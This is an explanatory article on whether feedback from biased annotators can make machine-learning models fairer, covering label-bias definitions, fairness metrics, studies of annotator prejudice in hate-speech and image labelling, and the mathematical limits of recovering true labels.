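# Can feedback from biased people make a machine-learning model fairer?

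## How a model learns from people, and what a biased label is

Many machine-learning models learn from people. A model that screens job applications may learn from recruiters' past decisions, a filter for abusive posts from paid readers' judgments, and a chatbot from people's choices between two draft answers. If the people who supply this feedback are prejudiced against some of the groups the model will later judge, the model can learn their prejudices. A developer can respond by collecting more feedback or by choosing more carefully which feedback to collect. Whether either step makes the model fairer depends on what kind of error the feedback contains and how the developer measures fairness.

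### Learning from labels

The usual method is supervised learning. A developer gathers examples, obtains a label for each one, and fits a model that predicts the label from the example's features. In a loan model, the features might be an applicant's income and past debts, and the label might be whether the applicant is creditworthy. Fitting means adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible, so the labels are the only standard of success. If an annotator (a person who supplies labels, explanations or preferences for training) keeps marking creditworthy applicants from one district as bad risks, a model that does the same will score better in training than one that judges those applicants correctly.

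Some labels cost nothing, like the spam flags that people put on their own email. Others are very expensive. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, gives the case of speech, where marking the individual sounds in one minute of audio can take a trained linguist nearly seven hours. Active learning is a response to that cost. The algorithm selects the examples that a person should label next, in a cycle:

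1. The developer trains a first model on a handful of labelled examples.
2. The algorithm scores every example in a large unlabelled pool by how much its label would be likely to help.
3. A person labels the example with the highest score. The literature calls this person the oracle.
4. The developer adds the new label to the training set, retrains the model, and goes back to the second step until the labelling budget runs out.

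The most common scoring rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the example whose label the current model is least sure of. A standard measure of that uncertainty is entropy:

H(x) = − Σ P(y | x) log P(y | x)

Here x is the example, P(y | x) is the probability the model gives to label y, and the sum is over all possible labels. With base-2 logarithms, if the model gives an applicant a 50% chance of being creditworthy, the entropy is 1 bit. It falls to about 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. When there are only two possible labels, the rule is equivalent to picking the example whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5.

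Uncertainty sampling can make a model much more accurate with the same number of labels. In an artificial two-class problem from 2009, Settles found that accuracy was 0.7 with 30 labels chosen at random and 0.9 with 30 chosen by uncertainty sampling. On real messages about baseball and hockey, the same change raised accuracy from 0.73 to 0.81, again with 30 labels. The oracle could hardly be wrong in either test, though, because the artificial points had known classes from the start and the newsgroup in which each message appeared determined its label.

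Research on active learning has mostly kept that assumption, even where fairness is the aim. In *Fair Active Learning*, Anahideh, Asudeh and Thirumuruganathan (2021) proposed scoring each example by its entropy plus the expected reduction in unfairness from labelling it. One of their motivating cases is a model that predicts reoffending for judges who set bail. They warn that a defendant's prior arrests are a racially biased stand-in for the truth, and that a model trained on them will be unfair. Their algorithm still treats the "expert oracle's" answers as true labels.

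People can also give feedback that is richer than a label. In a rationale, a person marks the words or features that justify the label. Someone who labels a message as hockey might highlight "puck", and the model can then be trained to rely on that word. In a pairwise preference, a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the one they prefer. Developers of language models use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Both forms of feedback can be biased, as labels can. An annotator may highlight a dialect word as the reason for calling a post abusive, or prefer the answer that repeats a stereotype, and ordinary training treats the highlight or the choice as correct.

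### Target labels and recorded labels

To talk about a wrong label at all, one needs two labels for the same example. The target label, written Y*, is the answer the model ought to learn, such as whether an applicant really is qualified. The recorded label, written Ỹ, is the answer in the training data. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, whose simulations show active learning making a model less fair when the labels are biased, define label bias by comparing how often the two agree. Label bias exists when, for some group g,

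P(Y* = Ỹ | G = g) ≠ P(Y* = Ỹ | G ≠ g)

where G is the group to which a person belongs. It follows, as they point out, that nobody can establish label bias from the data alone. A record of who earns more than $50,000 a year may be perfectly accurate as a record of income and badly biased as a record of skill. The data are the same in both cases; what changes is the target.

Label bias differs from random label noise, meaning errors that favour no group and tend to cancel when many labels are combined. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research that helps to show why. They write the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t as

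Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

The term μ_j is the item's true value, and the other terms are errors. The error β_j comes from the item's difficulty, ρ_i from the annotator's stable tendencies, and σ_ijt from passing causes such as tiredness or distraction. Passing errors average out as more labels are collected. Stable tendencies also average out if different annotators lean in different directions, but if most of them lean the same way, that bias remains however many labels they provide.

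Even this model is too simple to describe prejudice, because it gives each annotator the same ρ for every item. That can describe a recruiter who is strict with everyone, but describing one who is strict only with women requires a ρ that varies with the group being judged. For subjective tasks such as spotting hate speech, Chew and colleagues also let the true value differ between annotators. The target label then depends partly on whose judgement should count, which a developer must decide before anyone can measure bias.

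### A bias that the formula misses

The definition by agreement can leave out bias that favours one group. For example, groups A and B might each have 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified. An annotator judges everyone correctly except for approving 10 unqualified people in A and rejecting 10 qualified people in B. Recorded and target labels agree for 90 of the 100 people in each group, so the two probabilities in the formula are equal and, by this definition, there is no label bias. Yet the annotator approved 60 people in A and 40 in B, although the groups were equally qualified, and every mistake favoured A.

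The case is not far-fetched. *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning*, a paper from 2023, builds its *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2023)

 framework on the same pattern of error: with some probability ρ_A an undeserving member of the privileged group gets a favourable label, and with probability ρ_B a deserving member of the disadvantaged group loses one. It notes that earlier work from 2019 set the two rates equal. In the example above both rates are 10 in 50, or 20%. *How to be fair?* (2024) likewise counts unearned privilege as label bias, alongside direct discrimination against a minority.

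Li and colleagues' verbal definition of label bias is wider than their formula. They define it as a systematic mismatch whose underlying relationship differs between groups, which covers the annotator in the example. Measuring this bias requires counting wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately in each group. Group A then has a wrong-approval rate of 20% and a wrong-rejection rate of zero, and group B has the reverse.

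Researchers have arrived at a similar remedy for medical and other images. In image segmentation, an annotator outlines an object, and the label marks each pixel as inside or outside the outline. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) estimate the size and direction of the labelling error separately for each group. The direction is the number of pixels wrongly inside the outline minus the number wrongly outside it, as a share of the object's area. When they shrank the outlines on half of the women's pictures in a set of face images, the estimated error rate was 15.0% for women and roughly 3% for men, and the direction for women was −6.1%. Both numbers are necessary because a direction near zero can mean either that there are few errors or that many errors in opposite directions have cancelled out.

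*Fairness On The Ground* (2021) uses signal detection theory, a tool from psychology, for the same job. The theory separates a judge's ability to distinguish two kinds of case from the judge's tendency to say yes. A single rate of agreement cannot show that the annotator in the example says yes too readily in group A and too reluctantly in group B. But the method needs true answers to compare with the annotator's.

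The formula can also err in the other direction, by indicating label bias when the mistakes don't systematically disfavour anyone. For example, an annotator who knows little about group B may make more mistakes there, half of them generous and half harsh. These mistakes lower agreement in B, so the formula indicates label bias. Adding labels from other annotators could well fix that problem, but it wouldn't correct a reluctance to approve people in B that all the annotators share. Label bias is therefore better understood as systematic error that works against one group more than another.

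### Prejudice, poor proxies and faulty instruments

Prejudiced annotators are only one source of biased labels. Li and colleagues distinguish human labelling bias from two other problems that can look identical to it in the data.

Human labelling bias arises when a label is a person's judgement and that judgement systematically disfavours a group. In a study of image search, for example, people who showed more sexist attitudes on a standard questionnaire were less likely to notice and report gender bias in the results. If a developer used such reports to train a detector of gender bias, the detector would learn to miss the bias that those people missed.

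A badly chosen proxy is a different problem, because every label may be accurate. One widely used American algorithm selected patients for extra care by predicting their health costs as a proxy for their health needs. Black patients had less access to care, so their costs were lower than those of equally ill white patients. Because the algorithm predicted costs rather than needs, it put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones, even though the cost records were accurate.

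Measurement error occurs when the developer has chosen the right quantity but the instrument measures it inaccurately. Pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A model trained on oximeter readings will learn those errors.

The distinction matters because each problem needs a different fix. A better instrument solves the oximeter problem and a better target solves the cost problem, but neither corrects for a prejudiced judge. In practice the categories overlap. A company that uses past promotions as a measure of skill has picked a questionable proxy, and prejudiced managers may have decided those promotions. Ordinary fairness tests don't guard against a poor proxy, because a model can pass them while predicting the wrong quantity. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity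 of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) makes this point in arguing for separate tests of what a model predicts.

### Measuring fairness against the wrong labels

Research on biased feedback repeatedly uses four measures of fairness between groups. Here, Ŷ is the model's prediction, with Ŷ = 1 for the favourable outcome, and Y is the label used to check that prediction.

Demographic parity requires the model to give the favourable outcome to the same share of each group, so that P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B). Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to it. A lender could satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as it approved the same share of each group. And if the groups repay at different rates, even a perfect predictor of repayment would violate it.

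"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" proposes two alternatives that take into account who merits the favourable outcome. Equal opportunity requires that, among people who merit it, each group receives it equally often: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, B). Equalized odds also requires this for people who do not merit it, so the groups also have equal rates of wrong approval. A perfect predictor always meets both conditions.

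The accuracy gap is the difference between the two groups' shares of correct predictions, P(Ŷ = Y | A) − P(Ŷ = Y | B). It has the same form as the agreement formula for label bias and the same weakness, which is that it ignores the direction of errors. A model that copied the annotator who wrongly approved 10 people in A and wrongly rejected 10 in B would be 90% accurate in both groups, so its accuracy gap would be zero.

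All of these measures except demographic parity depend on Y, which Hardt and colleagues define as the true outcome. In practice, a developer usually has only the recorded label. *Fairness On The Ground* observes that researchers often admit their labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias.

In this example, each group again has 100 people, 50 of them qualified. This time the annotator approves all 50 qualified people in A but only 30 of the 50 in B, and rejects everyone else. One model copies the annotator exactly, and another correctly identifies who is qualified in every case. The table gives each result for group A first and group B second.

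| | Copying model, recorded labels | Copying model, target labels | Correct model, recorded labels | Correct model, target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share approved | 50% / 30% | 50% / 30% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| Approved among those with a favourable label | 100% / 100% | 100% / 60% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Approved among those with an unfavourable label | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 29% | 0% / 0% |
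| Accuracy | 100% / 100% | 100% / 80% | 100% / 80% | 100% / 100% |

Measured against the recorded labels, the copying model has no accuracy gap and satisfies both equal opportunity and equalized odds. Measured against the target labels, it rejects 20 of the 50 qualified people in B, an equal-opportunity gap of 40 points. The correct model's 20 extra approvals in B count as mistakes against the recorded labels, so it appears to be 100% accurate in A and 80% accurate in B, and it fails equalized odds. A developer who compared the two models' accuracy gaps on the recorded labels would choose the one that discriminates. A developer could close the correct model's apparent gap only by introducing real errors, for instance by rejecting those 20 qualified people.

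Both models fully satisfy equal opportunity when it is checked against the recorded labels, so this test can't distinguish them. Demographic parity works better here because the gap between 50% and 30% is visible without any labels. But the same gap would appear if only 30 people in B were qualified and the model were right about all of them. A developer who sees unequal approval rates still has to find out which situation is real.

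*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) describes the copying model's problem in general terms. A classifier can satisfy a fairness constraint (a condition it must meet during training) on the recorded labels while violating it on the true ones. The paper's theorems attribute this to labeling error rates that differ between groups. If annotators make each kind of mistake equally often in every group, a classifier that learned only from their labels and satisfies equalized odds on those labels also has equal true positive rates on the true ones.

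Even a small difference may matter. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) examined tools that predict reoffending, where the recorded label is a new arrest and the target is a new offence. On two real criminal-justice datasets, it found that even small biases in the labels could cast doubt on conclusions about a tool's fairness.

Later work on medical images could check the distortion directly because the same patients had two sets of labels. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) trained a model to outline breast tumours. They scored it from 0 to 1 on how closely its outlines overlapped with those drawn by expert radiologists, and again with those drawn by software. The gap between the best-served and worst-served age groups was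 0.040 by the experts' outlines and 0.056 by the software's, about 40% larger. They call this the "biased ruler" effect. Training on the software's outlines also made the model itself less fair, as the gap measured by the experts' outlines widened to 0.066.

Measuring a model against biased labels does not always exaggerate the gap between groups. In the face-image experiments of 2026, Parikh and colleagues raised the share of women's pictures with shrunken outlines from 50% to 75%. The gap between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points on the recorded labels but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 on the correct ones. Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026), in *False Confidence*, found a different pattern in neck scans. Machine-made labels made the differences between age groups smaller but statistically significant, because the labels resembled the model's own output so closely that much of the ordinary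 variation in scores disappeared. The model scored about 0.97 against the machine's labels and 0.89 against the experts'. This is close to the copying model in the table, and a developer with only the machine's labels would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

In these image studies, the faulty labels came from software or deliberate corruption. The studies therefore show that measuring against biased labels can mislead, but not how much prejudiced people would distort the labels. Finding that out requires data with both a human judgement and an independent outcome for the same person. *ABCFair* (2024) uses one such dataset, about school students, to compare fairness methods. The original records show whether each student succeeded. Other people then saw some of the student's details and guessed whether that student would succeed, so researchers can check these human labels against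 what happened.

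## Measurements of bias in human labels and rationales

The student records are unusual because they include an outcome to check the labels against. Few sets of labels do, and for some judgments, such as whether a tweet is offensive, no such outcome exists. Most researchers who study annotators therefore measure how much the labels change with the annotator, the group being judged or the wording of the instructions. These differences show that labels depend on something besides the item itself, but they don't show which labels are wrong. To find that out, researchers need a standard that does not come from the annotators, such as a known outcome, a simple count or a correct answer built into the task.

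### Dialect and offensive language

Much of this research concerns African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans though not limited to them. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets widely used to train detectors of abusive language. In the first, at least three paid online workers had labelled each of about 25,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. In the second, five workers had labelled each of 100,000 tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Twitter accounts don't usually state the author's race, so Sap and colleagues used an existing statistical model, built from 60 million tweets and census data, to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in the dialect.

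That likelihood had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and about 0.35 with "abusive" in the second, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations were much weaker for the most serious labels. The correlation with "hate speech" in the first collection was slightly negative (−0.06). The correlation with "hateful" in the second was 0.14, and it fell to 0.05 without the tweets that contained a reclaimed slur, a word that its former targets now use among themselves.

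These correlations alone do not establish label bias. They would also appear if the tweets in one dialect really were more offensive. The tweets in the first collection came from searches for terms in a hate-speech database, so the sample was far from typical. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, but add that testing this would require a deep understanding of the social norms around profanity.

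The 2019 paper also gives a few examples that can be checked against an outside standard. Perspective, a toxicity detector from a Google sister company, was trained on crowdworkers' labels. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. The linguist Arthur Spears had written in 1998 that speakers of the dialect understand such phrases as harmless. By that standard the second score is a mistake, but the model made it, and we can only infer that the annotators contributed to it.

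In the 2019 paper, Sap and colleagues also trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that annotators had not called offensive, the first classifier flagged 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. The corresponding rates for the second classifier and the label "abusive" were 26% and 4.5%. These rates are calculated as if the annotators' labels were correct, so they include only the errors that the classifiers added. The first classifier was more accurate on African American English (94%) than on white-aligned English (88%), probably because annotators had called so many of the dialect tweets offensive. A developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier favoured African American English, even though it flagged inoffensive tweets in that dialect five times as often.

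The difference also appeared when race was self-reported instead of estimated. On 5.4 million tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey, the first classifier gave the label "offensive" an average probability of 20% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors.

### Telling annotators about dialect or race

If annotators misjudge these tweets because they don't know the dialect, information about it should change their labels. Sap and colleagues tested this with 1,351 tweets from the two collections. They split the paid workers into three groups and gathered five judgements of each tweet from each group. The 110 workers in the control group saw only the text. Another 143 also saw which dialect the tweet was probably in, and 81 saw the text and the author's likely race. Everyone was asked whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

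In the control group, workers answered 42.5% of the time that an African American English tweet could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% among workers who saw the dialect and 30.1% among those who saw the likely race. On the more personal question, workers answered "yes" 26.9% of the time in the control group, 23.2% with the dialect and 18.0% with the race. Only the effect of race was statistically significant for that question.

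So a short note could remove between a fifth and a third of the "yes" answers to the first question. It is less clear that the workers had come to see the tweets differently, because the instructions not only named a dialect but also stated that certain words are harmless when Black people use them. The version about race included sample tweets with the expected answers. The instructions also warned that people whose answers differed greatly from what the researchers were looking for might get less work. Some workers may simply have complied. Sap and colleagues also suggest that workers, three quarters of whom were white, may not have wanted to seem prejudiced.

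A developer can therefore use instructions to shift a whole pool of annotators at once, but the shift can also increase bias. In *Blind Spots and Biases*, a short review of research on annotators, Gautam and Srinath (2024) warn that instructions can prime people for or against a kind of content, and that people may give too much weight to information depending on when they receive it.

### Annotators' beliefs

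Two years later, the same research group studied the people who judge tweets. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swear words. The participants then filled in questionnaires about their attitudes, including a standard scale of racist beliefs that covers resentment of minorities and denial of racial inequality.

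Participants' ratings of the anti-Black posts were much more closely related to their beliefs than to their race. Those who scored higher for racist beliefs rated the posts as less racist on average (a correlation of −0.57), and these beliefs accounted for about a third of the variation between participants. People who thought hate speech harmful gave higher ratings (0.53), and conservatives gave lower ones (−0.44). On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black participants gave the posts an average of 3.85 and white participants 3.59, and the two groups' ratings of racism did not differ significantly.

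One of the five posts read "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". The researchers had chosen it as an example of prejudice, so a participant who called it not at all racist was wrong by their standard. This is closer to a demonstrated error than to a difference of opinion, although the standard is a judgement by a few people.

For posts in African American English, the results were much weaker. Racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with ratings of racism and no significant correlation with ratings of offensiveness. To the researchers' surprise, Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts. Vulgarity may explain the difference from the 2019 results, since many tweets in the older collections contained vulgar words and these five posts did not. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, including 270 in African American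 English that could also be vulgar. Conservatives rated the dialect posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist than others did. Their tendency to see racism was more than twice as strong for posts that contained the reclaimed slur (a coefficient of 0.47 in the statistical model) as for the dialect posts as a whole (0.21).

Black and white annotators could agree about the dialect and both be wrong, since many Black Americans don't use it and might be unfamiliar with it too. Also, only about 80 of the 641 participants were Black. Still, the study gives developers reason to doubt that recruiting annotators by race alone will balance the labels, because beliefs predicted ratings of prejudiced posts far better than race did. Developers rarely ask annotators about their beliefs.

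Sap and colleagues also tested whether Perspective's scores reflect these attitudes. Its scores for anti-Black posts correlated more strongly with the racism ratings given by people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those given by people who scored low (0.17). The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the researchers describe the analysis as a pilot.

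### Sexism and the reporting of bias

Prejudice can also affect whether people notice bias when asked to look for it. In the image-search study *Investigating User Perception of Gender Bias in Image Search*, by Otterbacher, Checco and colleagues (2018), more sexist people reported less gender bias. The researchers showed grids of nine pictures to 280 online workers in Britain, the United States and India. The workers first described each grid without knowing where the pictures came from. They then learned that a search engine had returned them for a query such as "smart person", and rated how objective the results were. Finally, they completed a questionnaire measuring hostile sexism, which is open antipathy to women, and benevolent sexism, which is a favourable but traditional view of them.

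The results for "smart person" showed mostly men and those for "warm person" mostly women, yet only 70 of the 280 workers rated the first set as not objective, and only 92 the second. Each extra point on a scale of benevolent sexism lowered the odds that a worker would report the skew by about 54% for "smart person" and 40% for "warm person", after allowing for country, age, gender and experience. Hostile sexism had no significant effect. Neither kind of sexism predicted the ratings for "aggressive person", which returned mostly men, or "anxious person", which returned mostly women.

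Anyone can check the skew in this study by counting the men and women in the pictures. But whether a skewed set is "not objective" is partly a matter of opinion, so the workers who accepted it had not necessarily miscounted. The effect appeared for only two of the four queries, and Otterbacher and colleagues call the correlations in a more detailed model of how people perceived the pictures "rather weak". Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who wants to crowdsource reports of bias. The people least likely to report a stereotype were those who held a flattering version of it, and screening out openly hostile annotators would not have removed them.

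### Same label, different reasons

Two people may agree that a review is positive but mark different words as their rationales. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, measured how often this happens. They collected labels and rationales from 744 people in six equal-sized groups: Black, Latino and white annotators, each split into people under 36 and people over 37. The annotators judged the sentiment of film and customer reviews or answered common-sense questions, then marked the words that supported their choice. One person from each group judged each item.

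Jakobsen and colleagues compared rationales only on items that all six people had labelled the same way, so that differences in label could not explain differences in rationale. These items were 209 of 480 customer-review sentences, 152 of 263 film-review sentences and 161 of 500 common-sense questions. The study's main measure is an F1 score, which is twice the number of words that two people both marked, divided by the number one marked plus the number the other marked. If each person marks four words and they have two in common, the score is 0.5.

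Annotators' reasons still differed, even when they gave the same answer. For example, one question asked where people would be standing in a line outside. Everyone might answer "bus depot", but one person could mark "people standing" as the reason and another "a line outside". On average, white annotators' rationales were the most similar to those of other groups. Young Black annotators' rationales were the least similar, especially for the reviews.

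It is harder to say how much of this comes from group membership. Each item had only one annotator from each group, so we cannot tell how much two young Black annotators, or two older white ones, would have differed from each other. The groups were also more distinct than they are in real populations, because Jakobsen and colleagues left out people whose stated ethnicity did not match their recruitment profile, many of them Latino people who also identified as white. But each group had at least 26 annotators per dataset, and broadly similar differences appeared across the datasets, so a few unusual annotators are unlikely to explain them.

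Jakobsen and colleagues then tested which annotators' rationales best matched the words that language models relied on. They trained 16 models of the time, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa, on the same tasks and used two techniques to estimate which words had most influenced each prediction. On the reviews, these words matched the rationales of older annotators better than those of younger ones within each ethnic group, except for young white annotators on film reviews. The gap was modest. With one technique, the average F1 score between models and people was 0.29, and the best-matched and worst-matched groups differed by about 0.05. Larger models did not have smaller gaps. The study did not include models that generate text, so it provides little evidence about today's chatbots.

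These results show that a developer who trains a model on rationales but checks only its labels could teach it one group's way of reading without noticing. A model that matched a group's labels well did not necessarily match its reasons. The results don't show that any group's reasons are wrong, because there is no outside standard for which words justify the label "positive".

### Annotators who learn from the model

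So far we have treated the annotator's bias as fixed, like the stable tendency ρ in Chew and colleagues' formula, but it may change once annotators can see the model's predictions, as they often can in interactive labelling. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied this with a task that has a correct answer. Fifty people saw 100 grids of 12 faces, each for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The faces were computer-generated blends of sad and happy expressions. Half the grids were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

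Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on those 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of new grids as "more sad". They trained the network again on other sets of labels to find out why the bias had grown. In the table, bias is the percentage of "more sad" classifications minus the correct 50%.

| Labels used for training | Share of labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network | Network's accuracy |
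|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 1 | 96% |
| Correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 | 3 | 94% |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 | 15 | 66% |
| Random answers, 53% of them "more sad" | 50% | 3 | 50 | 50% |

The last row shows why this happens. If labels are random but lean slightly towards "more sad", the faces contain no clue to the label, so the network matches the most labels (53%) by answering "more sad" every time. People's answers lie between this extreme and the accurate labels. Random label noise can therefore turn a small shared bias into a large one when a model has to pick the more likely label for each item, unless a developer averages out the noise.

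In the final stage, new participants gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They switched in 33% of the cases where the network disagreed with them. More importantly, the first answers they gave, before seeing the network's response to each grid, also became more biased. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the network, an average of 56.3% while working with it, and 61.4% in the last block of trials. Participants who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased. When the researchers described the network as another person, its influence was weaker but did not disappear.

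The correct answers were known, so this bias is a demonstrated error, and the model caused part of it. However, a tendency to see sadness in faces does not disadvantage any group, and glancing at faces for half a second is not much like reading a job application. Glickman and Sharot report similar effects in other experiments, including one with a widely used image generator. They also found that an accurate system improved people's judgements.

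An older experiment on a social stereotype found a smaller effect. Volunteers estimated how many men and women worked in various jobs, then estimated again two weeks later after seeing image-search results that researchers had skewed. The University of Washington (2015) reported that the skewed results accounted for 7% of the second estimates. The study did not test whether the change lasted.

Developers now often ask people to review labels that a language model has suggested. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this practice on subjective tasks, where more than one answer may be reasonable. The suggestions made crowdworkers more confident but not faster. The workers adopted many of the suggestions, and the distribution of labels changed significantly.

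When Schroeder and colleagues used the new labels to evaluate language models, the models' scores rose. Suppose that unaided annotators agree with a model on 70 items out of 100. If they see its suggestions and switch to its answer on a third of the other 30, as often as participants did in the face experiment, agreement rises to 80 although the model has not improved. As with the machine-made outlines in medical images, the labels have become more like the output of the model they are supposed to test. They are therefore no longer an independent check, though on a subjective task this does not prove that they are worse.

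### Warnings and fairness explanations

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment on whether people resist a model's influence when they know it is biased. The 1,411 participants, who worked in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany, chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. Some had no advice, some had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

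The participants followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Without advice, they had slightly favoured women over men with similar profiles. The fair model removed that preference, and the discriminatory model turned it into a preference for men. The discriminatory model also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. The participants' stated preferences affected their choices as much with a model as without one, so the advice seems to have acted alongside their prejudices without replacing them.

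A more specific warning might work better. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 Americans, half of them Black and half white, to decide whether to grant parole. The cases came from real criminal records, which the researchers had altered so that race and sex were unrelated to reoffending. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with a model's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the model was and against whom. The researchers made up both the recommendations, which were right exactly half the time, and the charts, which carried no useful information about any case.

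The main measure was the absolute difference between a participant's accuracy on Black candidates and on white candidates. It averaged 26.6 percentage points when people decided alone, 16.7 with recommendations, and 11.1 with both recommendations and charts. Daish and colleagues conclude that fairness explanations made people's decisions fairer.

A simpler explanation is that participants made fewer decisions alone (8) than with recommendations (16) or charts (32). An absolute difference is never negative, so chance errors raise its average, and they raise it more when there are fewer decisions. The last column below gives the average gap for an imaginary participant who has no racial bias and is right 60% of the time about each group. The real participants were about that accurate, and their accuracy did not change significantly between conditions.

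| Condition | Decisions per person | Observed accuracy gap by race | Gap expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | about 27 points |
| With recommendations | 16 | 16.7 points | about 19 points |
| With recommendations and charts | 32 | 11.1 points | about 14 points |

The observed gaps are no larger than chance would produce, so they are weak evidence that people were biased at the start or became less biased later. Judging by the figures in the table, the unequal numbers of decisions seem to have mattered, although Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation before the experiment that they would not.

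The share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% when people decided alone to 63% with the charts, which is one other sign of a real change. But that share is also unstable when each person denies parole only a few times, and participants agreed with the model about as often with the charts (57%) as without them (59%). Giving everyone the same number of decisions in each condition would settle whether the charts affected the accuracy gap.

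## Mathematical results on recovering the truth from biased labels

Glickman and Sharot could measure people's bias because they knew which faces were sadder. A developer who has only the labels cannot do the same, because a biased annotator and an accurate one can produce identical data. Researchers who study biased labels mathematically therefore try to determine what else a developer would have to know or assume.

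### Two worlds with the same labels

Suppose half the applicants in group B have a strong record and half have a weak one. If 80% of those with a strong record and 20% of those with a weak record are qualified, then half the group is qualified. The annotator never approves an unqualified person but rejects 40% of the qualified ones at random. The labels are then positive for 48% of applicants with a strong record, 12% of those with a weak record and 30% of the whole group.

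Now suppose instead that the annotator is always right, but fewer people in B are qualified.

| | Strong record | Weak record | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased annotator: share qualified | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Biased annotator: share labelled qualified | 48% | 12% | 30% |
| Accurate annotator: share qualified | 48% | 12% | 30% |
| Accurate annotator: share labelled qualified | 48% | 12% | 30% |

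Collecting more labels would give more precise estimates of the 48% and the 12%, but those figures are the same in both cases. Active learning can't distinguish the cases either. It can select more strong records or more weak ones for labeling, but a strong record has a 48% chance of a positive label whether the annotator is biased or not. Asking more annotators doesn't help if most of them share the bias.

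This argument assumes that the annotator would give the same answer if asked twice about the same person. If the annotator decided at random each time, asking repeatedly about the same qualified person would reveal mixed answers.

The ambiguity matters because the two cases call for different decisions. If the annotator is biased, an accurate model should accept people in B with strong records. If the annotator is right, slightly more than half of those people are unqualified, so the most accurate model rejects them.

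More labels can even make a model's decisions worse. If a model follows the majority of the biased annotator's labels for strong records in B, it makes the right decision only when chance produces a positive majority. This happens about 42% of the time with 25 such labels, about 10% of the time with 1,000, and almost never with 10,000.

### What could tell the two worlds apart

Statisticians face this problem in positive-unlabelled learning, where some positive examples are labelled and all other examples are unlabelled. A survey, *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), explains that a missing label may mean either that positives are rare or that annotators seldom label them. It lists assumptions that would let a developer tell these explanations apart. One is that some identifiable kind of example is always positive. If everyone in B with a certain licence were qualified and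 the annotator approved 60% of them, a developer could infer that the annotator rejects 40% of qualified people in B. But the developer would need another source to show that all licence holders are qualified, and would have to assume that the annotator treats them like other qualified people in B.

A different kind of check may also help. *JABER* (2026) models how labels are checked when people and AI systems may share a bias. In a simplified version, a check's result rises by w if a label is correct and falls by w if it is wrong, and the shared bias adds d to the result for a wrong label. If d = 2w, the wrong label scores −w + 2w = w, the same as a correct one, so repeating the check will never expose it. Another check can expose it if bias and correctness affect that check's results in a different proportion.

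Comparing the labels with a model's predictions is less reliable. Parikh and colleagues warn that the two may disagree because the labels are biased, because the model is wrong, or because one group's images are harder. In their most severe test, the model learned the corrupted labels, so the disagreement understated the bias.

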